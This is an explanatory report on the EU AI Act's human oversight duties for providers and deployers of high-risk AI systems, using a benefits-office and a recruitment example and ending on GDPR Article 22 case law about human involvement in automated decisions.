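# Human oversight duties for deployers of high-risk AI systems

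## What human oversight is and who owes it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations that use AI to make decisions about people increasingly have a legal duty to arrange this oversight. A leading example is the European Union's AI Act, which imposes strict rules on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is used in a listed area such as hiring, credit, asylum or policing. The rules for the listed areas apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

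Suppose a caseworker in a city's benefits office opens a file and finds a ten-page assessment of an applicant. An AI system wrote it overnight from interview notes, medical letters and payment records. It describes the applicant's health, household and income, and recommends refusal. Two buttons, approve and reject, appear below the last line.

The company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The city is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, defines both roles. The caseworker is the overseer, because the city has assigned them human oversight. The applicant is the affected person, who is subject to the result but never sees the system's controls. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that in some organisations different people use the system and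 oversee it. Here the caseworker does both.

The Act divides the duty between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can effectively oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article places a duty on the caseworker personally.

The benefits office is invented, but real ones resemble it. In 2026 Nevada's employment department was preparing to use a Google-run tool that reads the record of an unemployment appeal and writes a ruling, which a referee must then approve. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and that the human check could add 10 to 30 more. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong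 Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents, but the department's director said these faults had since been fixed. In Britain, AI transcription tools already draft statutory assessments and case notes for social workers, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*, which describes a study based on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities.

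### Monitoring, reviewing, overriding and stopping

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, a person who works near the system is not overseeing it until someone assigns them the job and trains them for it.

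The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines oversight similarly but adds a standard of quality. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" when the human's active involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm.

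Human oversight covers several jobs, which may or may not fall to the same person. Monitoring means following the system over time. For example, an official who compares three months of assessments might notice that the system understates the rent of people who sublet, a pattern that no caseworker could see from a single file. Reviewing means checking one output against the evidence for it. Overriding means setting aside, changing or reversing an output. Stopping means taking the system out of use, for everyone or for some class of cases.

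The caseworker's two buttons allow a review and a crude override, but they don't let her stop the system, so the city needs someone else who can. Gaube and colleagues divide these powers the same way in a worked example from a hospital. A radiologist changes the AI tool's report, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor.

A stop button is a poor substitute for smaller interventions. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of automatic braking in trucks. Cars that cut in close when joining a motorway trigger braking the driver does not want, so some drivers switch the assistant off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. When a full stop means a costly restart, people tend to let the process run despite doubts. Herrmann therefore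 wants controls that let people change how the system handles a single case or a limited period without shutting it down.

### Acting before the decision and supervising it

Human oversight is usually called "human in the loop", but the phrase is imprecise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human feedback helps train the model.

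Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting oversight arrangements by the person's causal role, which depends on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be made without them, the person is *in* the loop and their role is constitutive. If the decision goes ahead anyway, but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden it, they are *on* the loop and their role is corrective. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. The scale treats this as one more step, but if the human falls asleep, the computer still acts at level 6, whereas at level 5 it does not.

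By this test the caseworker is in the loop, since no assessment takes effect without her click. If the city changed the software to send out unopened assessments after 48 hours, she would be on the loop, even though her screen and buttons would be the same.

Baum and Laux also claim, more contentiously, that human oversight proper is always an on-the-loop role. They define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and in a position to monitor operations consciously and, if necessary, intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. A person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judging, does not meet that definition. They reason that someone whose action the process needs is part of it, and may lose the distance a supervisor requires. One person can both take part in the process and oversee it, but Baum and Laux treat this as a design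 problem. They suggest placing an independent overseer at a higher level, or having the software flag disagreements between the frontline worker's judgement and an independent benchmark.

The claim does not fit the AI Act perfectly. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement is a gate, yet the Act places it under human oversight. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, so this does not refute their claim. Their narrower point seems secure: a compulsory click proves that a person was present, but not that the person could judge the output or did so.

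Oversight also differs in timing. A supervisor can watch decisions live, set limits before the system runs (for instance, by barring it from drafting refusals for homeless applicants), or review a week's logs and adjust the system for the future. Baum and Laux call the last arrangement asynchronous, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies that label to a system that people reviewed periodically. If the city holds all its letters until a Friday review, Baum and Laux class that with live supervision despite the delay, because the reviewer can still change each letter.

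Review after a complaint comes later than oversight during a decision. By the time an applicant appeals a refusal, the decision has usually taken effect, and the rent may have gone unpaid. This review also depends on the affected person noticing the error and having the energy to contest it. The EDPS concentrates on oversight of running systems because a human can still intervene before the output takes effect. The two kinds of oversight can overlap. In Nevada, an AI tool drafts the ruling when a claimant appeals. The second look the claimant asked for therefore starts from the tool's draft, and the referee who signs the ruling is overseeing a decision as it is made as well as reviewing a complaint.

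### Automation bias and misplaced blame

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a diligent caseworker who has read forty sound assessments has some reason to expect the forty-first to be sound, and she reads it faster. Nevada state senator Skip Daly described the worry this way: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." According to the EDPS, operators also defer to a system because it seems to know more than they do, and because they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Experiments have measured automation bias in radiologists, among others.

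A sign-off rule does not ensure careful checking. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied transcription tools that require a social worker to sign off the text before it can move forward. It found that some workers spend an hour checking and others skim in minutes, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation that advises on social care law. The EDPS considers a decision in effect automated if the human accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

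When an error gets through, the person who signed is the easiest to find and risks taking the blame. Elish (2019) named this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first full case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident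 primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she argues that designers had withheld the information the operators needed, and that managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and cut corners on valve tests.

Blame is less public in an office than at a reactor, but the British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal repercussions for errors in AI-generated case notes. Whether such blame is fair depends on what the worker could have known and done. Gaube and colleagues' preconditions for oversight include access to the right information and the authority, skill and practical means to act. A caseworker who had the interview notes open and did not look at them bears some responsibility, but if her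 screen showed only the finished assessment, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed and bought the system.

### Three kinds of control

Suppose the ten-page assessment is accurate except for one sentence on page seven, which says the applicant has had suicidal thoughts. In the interview, the applicant was talking about a brother. CARE (2026), a British charity, reports that AI transcription tools have made this kind of error, putting false warnings of suicidal ideation into official care records. What the caseworker can do about the sentence depends on the controls the system gives her.

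With an approve-or-reject control, she can only accept or refuse the whole output. If she approves it, the false warning enters the file under her name. Rejecting it discards nine accurate pages along with the warning, and unless the control includes a comment box, nobody learns which sentence was wrong.

Free editing lets her change any part of the draft. She can delete the false warning and keep the rest, but only if she finds it, and the text doesn't help her because the false sentence looks exactly like the true ones around it. Nevada's plan seems to be an example of free editing. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI* reports that a reviewer who disagrees has the document revised, and the agency investigates what happened.

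Claim-level review shows her each claim, or each important one, with its evidence, and she accepts, corrects or removes each separately. The warning would appear beside the passage in the interview notes where the applicant mentions the brother. This control directs her attention and gives her the power to act. It also takes time, and a tired reviewer can approve sixty separate claims with as little thought as she would give to a single approval of them all.

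Herrmann's taxonomy of interventions captures part of this distinction. It ranks interventions by mental effort, measured by how much planning they take. For AI decisions about individual cases, the lowest level is rejecting a result, and the next level includes modifying it. Herrmann derives the levels from theory and does not test them on users. The ranking covers only the effort after a person has decided to intervene, but with a long text, much of the work comes earlier, in finding the mistake.

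### Scores, long texts and separable claims

If the system had given the applicant a risk score of 72, two buttons would have suited the output better. A reviewer can sensibly accept or refuse a score or a yes/no recommendation, because each is a single item, but it is hard to know whether either is right. A bare number contains no statement that the caseworker can check against a document, so she has to form her own view of the whole case and compare it with the score.

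A long text is easier to check in one respect, because its statements refer to facts in the file. But some of its many statements may be true and others false, and the caseworker has to give a single verdict on all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessment contains 60 checkable statements, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent. A caseworker who rejected every draft with an error would send back nearly half, most of them for one bad sentence. Real errors may well cluster, since one misread letter can introduce errors throughout a paragraph. More drafts would then be free of errors, but the caseworker would still have to give one verdict on a mix of true and false statements in the rest.

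Success rates for whole decisions can hide legal errors, because a ruling can reach the correct result and still cite the wrong law. Nevada's contract with Google required that state workers judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. The department's director noted that these determinations could end up in court.

Claim-level review requires splitting a text into claims. A claim here is a single statement that someone can check as true or false without the surrounding text. Ordinary prose rarely comes in that form. For example, nobody can check "she missed two more after that" without knowing who missed what, and when. Once those details are filled in, the statement becomes "The applicant missed the appointments of 4 and 11 March", which a reviewer can check against the appointment log.

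Claims are easier to check separately than to correct separately, because some depend on others. If the conclusion on page nine is that the applicant is unlikely to cooperate because of the missed appointments, but the log shows that the office had cancelled both, deleting the sentence about the appointments leaves that conclusion in place without support. The reviewer needs to see which statements depend on which. "Unlikely to cooperate" is also a judgement, which the caseworker may dispute but no single record can disprove.

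Omissions are even harder to catch. When Nevada's tool missed some of the appeal documents, the facts in those documents were missing from the draft, and a reviewer who checks only the sentences in the draft will not find them.

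## The EU AI Act: what deployers must do

Suppose a logistics company advertises 12 jobs for warehouse supervisors and receives 400 applications. It has bought a system that reads the applications, ranks the applicants and writes a paragraph about each one. A recruiter uses the ranking to choose whom to interview. The vendor is the provider, the company is the deployer and the recruiter is the overseer. Article 26 contains most of the company's duties under the AI Act, but whether it applies depends on how the Act classifies the system and when the vendor first sold it.

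### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk areas, includes recruitment. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. Ranking applicants is profiling, so the company's system is high-risk.

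A recruiter's involvement does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk. On 19 May 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on how to apply the high-risk categories. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A different position would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires every high-risk system to allow human oversight. If a human reviewer took a system out of the high-risk class, providers could avoid the rules by complying with part of them. Human work can still affect classification indirectly, because Article 6(3) depends partly on whether the system materially influences the decision. A tool that tidies the wording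 of an assessment the recruiter has already written may fall outside the class.

The draft is 167 pages long and covers only classification, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. It is not strictly binding, but Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) expects it to influence regulators. The consultation closed on 23 June 2026. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* expected the Commission to adopt a final version after reviewing the responses, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

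The rules for the Annex III areas, such as hiring and credit, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also set a new date of 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device. According to the recitals, the delay was due to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86.

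Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the vendor lawfully sold even one copy before then, it can keep selling the same type and model with no new obligations as long as the design stays the same. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the logistics company could use an old ranking system for years without any duties under Article 26. Vendors update software constantly, so much will depend on which updates count as significant.

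Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so public bodies do not get this open-ended exemption. A city benefits office that bought its assessment tool in 2026 would have until then. The law firm Cooley attributes the long deadline to slow public procurement.

### The duties in Article 26

If the Act applies, the company must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system according to its instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and the provider's intended human oversight measures. The company has to check that its own use falls within the intended purpose, since a tool designed for hiring warehouse staff may rank accountants badly. It then has to turn the instructions into a working procedure. If the instructions require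 recruiters to open the full application before rejecting anyone, the procedure must require that too, and the company must leave enough time for it. An authority could ask for the version of the instructions in force at the time, the procedure and the system's settings.

Article 26(2) sets out the oversight duty, but the Act does not define the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support that overseers must have. For a recruiter, competence plausibly means knowing what a warehouse supervisor does and what the ranking measures. Training would cover this system's known errors, and authority would include moving an applicant from rank 310 to the interview list without first persuading a manager. Support would mean little without time. At three minutes each, 400 applications take 20 hours to review, so if a company allows only one afternoon, most of them will go unread.

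The Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per overseer. It doesn't require a written assignment either, but a company without one would struggle to show that it had assigned anyone to oversight. Useful evidence would include a document naming the recruiter and her deputy, their training records, written authority to override the system, and figures for hours and applications. Data protection regulators' checklists are more specific about what such evidence should prove.

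The 2026 amendment softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers used to have to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The first paragraph of the amended article still binds deployers, but the article also gives the Commission and the member states a supporting role, and Cooley describes the change as a shift of the duty towards them. Article 26(2) did not change, so the recruiter still needs the competence and training for her task, while the softer rule helps the company with everyone else who uses AI at work.

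Article 26(4) requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Applicants write their own CVs, but the company writes the job description, sets the criteria and may upload records of past hires for the system to learn from. If nearly all those past hires were men from one depot, the system will apply the same skewed pattern to every application, so the recruiter will not see the problem in any single one. The company could show an authority a list of the data it supplies, its reason for including each kind, and the results of any check on how well the records represent the people who apply.

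The company must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass what it learns to the provider. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires more in two cases. The first is when the company has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable. It must then suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

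Suppose an analyst in the personnel department finds after four months that applicants who took a career break to care for children rank 90 places lower on average than similar applicants who did not. This does not prove discrimination, but the Act's wording requires only a "reason to consider" that the system "may" present a risk, so waiting for proof would be hard to justify. The company would need someone with the power to stop using the system that day, which is probably more power than it has given the recruiter. It could show the authority its monitoring reports and the dates when the analyst reported the problem and the company stopped using the system.

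The second event is a serious incident. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which includes deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify. The company must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty under Article 73, with a general limit of 15 days. The Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for such incidents, according to the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka.

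If EU financial services law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution meets the AI Act's monitoring duty by complying with those governance rules. This exception refers to monitoring, so the institution must still assign competent overseers. The duties to suspend and report probably still apply too, although they are in the same paragraph of the Act. The exception depends on who the deployer is, regardless of what the system does. As worded, it could let a bank that ranks job applicants rely on governance rules that regulators wrote with lending and capital in mind.

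Under Article 26(6), the company must keep the system's automatically generated logs, to the extent that the company controls them, for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. If the vendor hosts the system, the company may need a contract that gives it access to the logs. Six months is short for recruitment, because a rejected applicant may have longer than that to bring a discrimination claim, and a company that deletes its logs as soon as the Act allows may destroy evidence it later needs. However, data protection law also limits how long the company can keep them. Banks keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

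The logs may contain nothing about human oversight. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, it requires logs to record events relevant to risks and monitoring but does not mention the overseer. The ranking system's log might therefore show when the system ranked an applicant 212th but not whether the recruiter opened the application. To prove that oversight happened, the company needs its own record of who reviewed which applicants, what they changed and why.

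Employers must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before putting a high-risk system into use at the workplace. For the logistics company, this duty matters most for current staff who apply for promotion. Outside applicants are covered by Article 26(11), which requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people that the system is being used on them. According to the Act's recitals, the notice should also mention the system's purpose and the right to an explanation. A copy of the notice, with proof of when applicants saw it, would be enough to show compliance. A notice that told applicants "a human makes the final decision" but didn't mention the AI would not satisfy the duty.

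Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU's database and must not use it if it is missing. All deployers must cooperate with regulators, and those required to carry out a data protection impact assessment must draw on the provider's instructions to do so.

The strictest rule in Article 26 applies to police who run facial recognition on recorded footage to find a suspect. They need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except when first identifying a suspect from objective facts. They may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. Article 26 contains no such general ban for other deployers, so a ban on a company letting its ranking system reject applicants automatically would have to come from the GDPR.

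### What the provider must build

A recruiter can use only the powers that the system gives her, and Article 14 regulates these. Its first paragraph sets out the provider's general duty, which expressly covers the interface. The second states the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The fourth lists what the overseer must be able to do.

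| Article 14(4) | What the system must enable | What that could mean for the ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understanding its capacities and limits, and monitoring it for anomalies | Notes on the kinds of CV it reads badly, and a view of how rankings shift from month to month |
| (b) | Staying aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the application before the rank |
| (c) | Interpreting the output correctly | An explanation of what, if anything, separates rank 40 from rank 60 |
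| (d) | Deciding not to use it, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output | A way to move one applicant, or to work through the applications without a ranking |
| (e) | Intervening, or stopping it safely | A control that halts the ranking without losing applications |

These requirements vary in strength. Point (b) concerns awareness of automation bias, but a ranking can still sway a recruiter who is aware of that bias. A provider might try to satisfy this point with a sentence in the manual. Point (d) is much firmer because it names actions the overseer must be able to take. The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a given control would be excessive for its product. Whether the article ever requires control over parts of an output is also open to interpretation.

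*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, points out that Article 14(3) divides the measures into two kinds. The provider builds some into the system, where technically feasible, and leaves others for the deployer to carry out. It identifies both kinds before selling the system. In the recruitment case, the vendor would build the control for moving an applicant, and might leave it to the company to have a second recruiter read a sample of rejected applications. Article 26(3) leaves the company free to organise its own staff and resources to implement the measures the vendor has indicated.

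Under the two-person rule in the fifth paragraph, two people must separately verify a match made by a remote biometric identification system, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The rule does not cover systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan at an office door. EU or national law can also lift the rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, areas where a false match can have especially grave consequences.

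The word "separately" is important in the rule because a second officer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may just agree. The draft European standard on human oversight, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent and another on technical means of preventing the release of unreviewed matches. Both would build the rule into the software, so that compliance would not depend on the officers' discipline.

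### Where the division of labour fails

Suppose the vendor's screen shows each applicant's rank, the generated paragraph and "invite" and "reject" buttons, but no link from the paragraph to the CV. To check the statement that an applicant "has no experience of managing staff", the recruiter must find the CV in another program and read it. The company can order her to do this and pay for the extra hours, but it can't make the vendor add a link. Article 26 doesn't excuse a deployer whose provider has built a poor interface.

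An outsider is also unlikely to have examined the screen before the sale. Under Article 43, the providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, assess their own compliance. The provider therefore decides both which oversight measures are appropriate and whether it has provided them. A market surveillance authority can disagree later, but the system may have ranked thousands of people by then.

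On a literal reading, both parties could comply and the oversight could still fail. The vendor could argue that a "reject" button enables an override and that finer controls would be disproportionate. The company could show that its recruiter was trained and had full authority. Her lack of a practical way to find the false statement would not by itself mean that either had broken an express rule. A stricter reading is possible because Article 14(1) requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system, and support under Article 26(2) could include decent tools. It fits the purpose of the articles better, but regulators and courts have not been able to apply either reading because the duties are not yet in force.

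The company could build a better screen itself, but it might then take on the legal role of provider. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a "substantial modification" to it, meaning a change the provider did not plan for that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A screen that only adds links to the CV probably does neither, though the company would have to make that judgement itself. Data Protection Report notes that substantial modification is generally not an option with off-the-shelf tools that have a specific function.

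A deployer can more easily become a provider by accident in other ways. Data Protection Report lists putting one's own brand on someone else's high-risk system and creating an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. If the logistics company set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants instead of using the specialist vendor, it would owe the design duties in Article 14 as well as its duties as a deployer. The 2026 amendment gives such a company some help by requiring the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the original provider does not owe this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which a chatbot vendor can easily do in its terms.

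The company has the most influence before it signs the contract. It could run the system on last year's applications, plant some errors in the generated paragraphs and see whether its recruiters find them. It could make the purchase conditional on a better screen. After the purchase, it can report problems to the vendor, and it must suspend the system if oversight proves so weak that use as instructed may create an unacceptable risk. Suspending the system over a missing link would be expensive for a small employer that has already dismissed half its recruiters.

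Supervision can be divided too. Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model or one from another firm in its group. This exclusive power covers the deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If the ranking vendor falls under this rule, the AI Office judges the screen while a national authority judges the company's staffing. The national authority can ask the AI Office to look into the vendor, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

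The split between provider and deployer duties may widen for regulated products. The European Union amendment lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not Article 26, for certain products if sector rules already protect people equally well. A hospital could keep all its duties as a deployer while the maker of its diagnostic device followed medical device law in place of some or all of Article 14. The amendment also moves machinery out of most of the Act and requires the Commission to write equivalents of the provider's requirements, including Article 14, into machinery law. This requirement does not include Article 26, so a factory that uses AI-controlled machinery may have a machine designed for oversight but no duty under the AI Act to assign an overseer.

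### Missing standards and guidelines

Technical standards could settle some of this by stating what an adequate interface contains. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

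The draft standard prEN 18229-1 no longer covers human oversight, although older guidance often refers to it as the coming standard on the subject. Its earlier scope combined logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229*. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. It was then at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft. In June, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final.

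The draft standard prEN 18229-3 is devoted to human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft has clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload, and on functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. It also covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. One part concerns measures that a provider leaves to the deployer and includes a clause on "limitations on residual risk". If the final standard caps the risk that a provider may pass on in this way, it would narrow the gap that the logistics company faces.

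The standard would help the company only indirectly. DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and the presumption of conformity applies to the requirements for the system itself. No standard gives a deployer a similar presumption that it has assigned the right people or allowed them enough time.

Before the amendment, Article 96 required the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25. The amendment added Article 26, so the Commission must now also write guidelines on deployers' duties, though it has no deadline. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists two sets of guidelines among the Commission's plans for 2026, one on the high-risk requirements and one on the obligations of providers and deployers. Neither set seems to have appeared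 by early December. For now, a deployer deciding how much time counts as "necessary support" has only the Act's wording to go on.

### Oversight in the fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to describe their oversight arrangements in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

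The logistics company doesn't have to do the assessment because it is a private employer that provides no public service, and recruitment is not one of the uses that require an assessment from every deployer. A city that used the same system to hire clerks would have to do one. Applicants face much the same risk in both cases, so the duty depends more on the type of employer than on the danger of the system.

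The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what specific harm they could suffer and what the deployer will do if that happens. It must also describe how the deployer will implement human oversight according to the instructions for use. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. The city would therefore have to tell an authority in advance how its recruiters would oversee the ranking. Article 26 does not require the logistics company to make such a filing.

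On 16 November 2026 the European Commission released a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027. It also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on their own systems. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the order of Article 27(1), which includes the oversight arrangements, and an explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment and when. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final. The duty applies from 2 December 2027.

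The amendment also changed how this assessment fits with the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR may require. Deployers can now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection document or copy them into the new template. This saves work, but the reused text may not describe oversight in enough detail. A sentence such as "a member of staff reviews every decision" may have passed unnoticed in a document about data processing, but it leaves out the instructions for use, the reviewer's time and her power to disagree. The deployer must also update the assessment when its elements change. If the city halved its reviewing staff, for example, its description of oversight would no longer be accurate.

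### Explanations and fines

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision, such as rejected applicants, a way to check the deployer's oversight. They have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system in an Annex III area other than critical infrastructure, and must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

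Suppose the applicant at rank 310 asks the logistics company why she got no interview. If the recruiter read her application and found that it lacked a required licence, the company can say so. If the recruiter interviewed people from the top 30 and opened no applications below that, an honest answer is that she got no interview because of her rank. The company can't reliably give either answer unless it recorded what the recruiter did. Article 86 therefore gives the company a practical reason to keep this record, even though Article 12 does not require it.

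This right, set out in Article 86, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the amendment did not postpone it. But the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The most likely reading is that the right covers no systems before then, and older systems may stay outside it for as long as their design remains unchanged.

Under Article 99, the maximum fine for a breach of Article 26 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that breaches Article 14 faces the same maximum. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extends that treatment to "small mid-caps", the next size up. If the logistics company has 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million, it qualifies, and its maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million. Member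 states can also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a city and a private employer could face very different consequences for the same breach. The fines apply to operators, which include the company but not the recruiter it employs.

Articles 27 and 86 are not on the list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum fine, so a city that skipped its impact assessment or a company that refused an explanation would face whatever penalty national law provides. But under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can fine the deployers it supervises up to that maximum for breaching any applicable provision, including those not on the list. A technology company that ranked its own job applicants with a system built on its own model could therefore face an EU-level fine for refusing an explanation, while any penalty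 for the logistics company would depend on national law.

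## Drivers and borrowers: when courts treated human involvement as a formality

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, usually forbids companies from letting a ranking system reject job applicants when nobody has read their applications. It has applied since 2018, and courts have since ruled on what kind of human involvement takes a decision outside the ban. The leading cases concern drivers who lost access to a ride-hailing app and borrowers with poor credit scores.

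### What Article 22 restricts

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice set out three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The court reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

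The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

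*Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) explains that a human can therefore enter the process at two points. Someone must take part before the decision affects the person, unless an exception applies, in which case someone need only step in afterwards, on request. A lender that relies on the contract exception needs enough reviewers for the applicants who complain, while one that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs enough for every application. Reviewing every application costs more, which gives companies a reason to present a superficial review as a real one.

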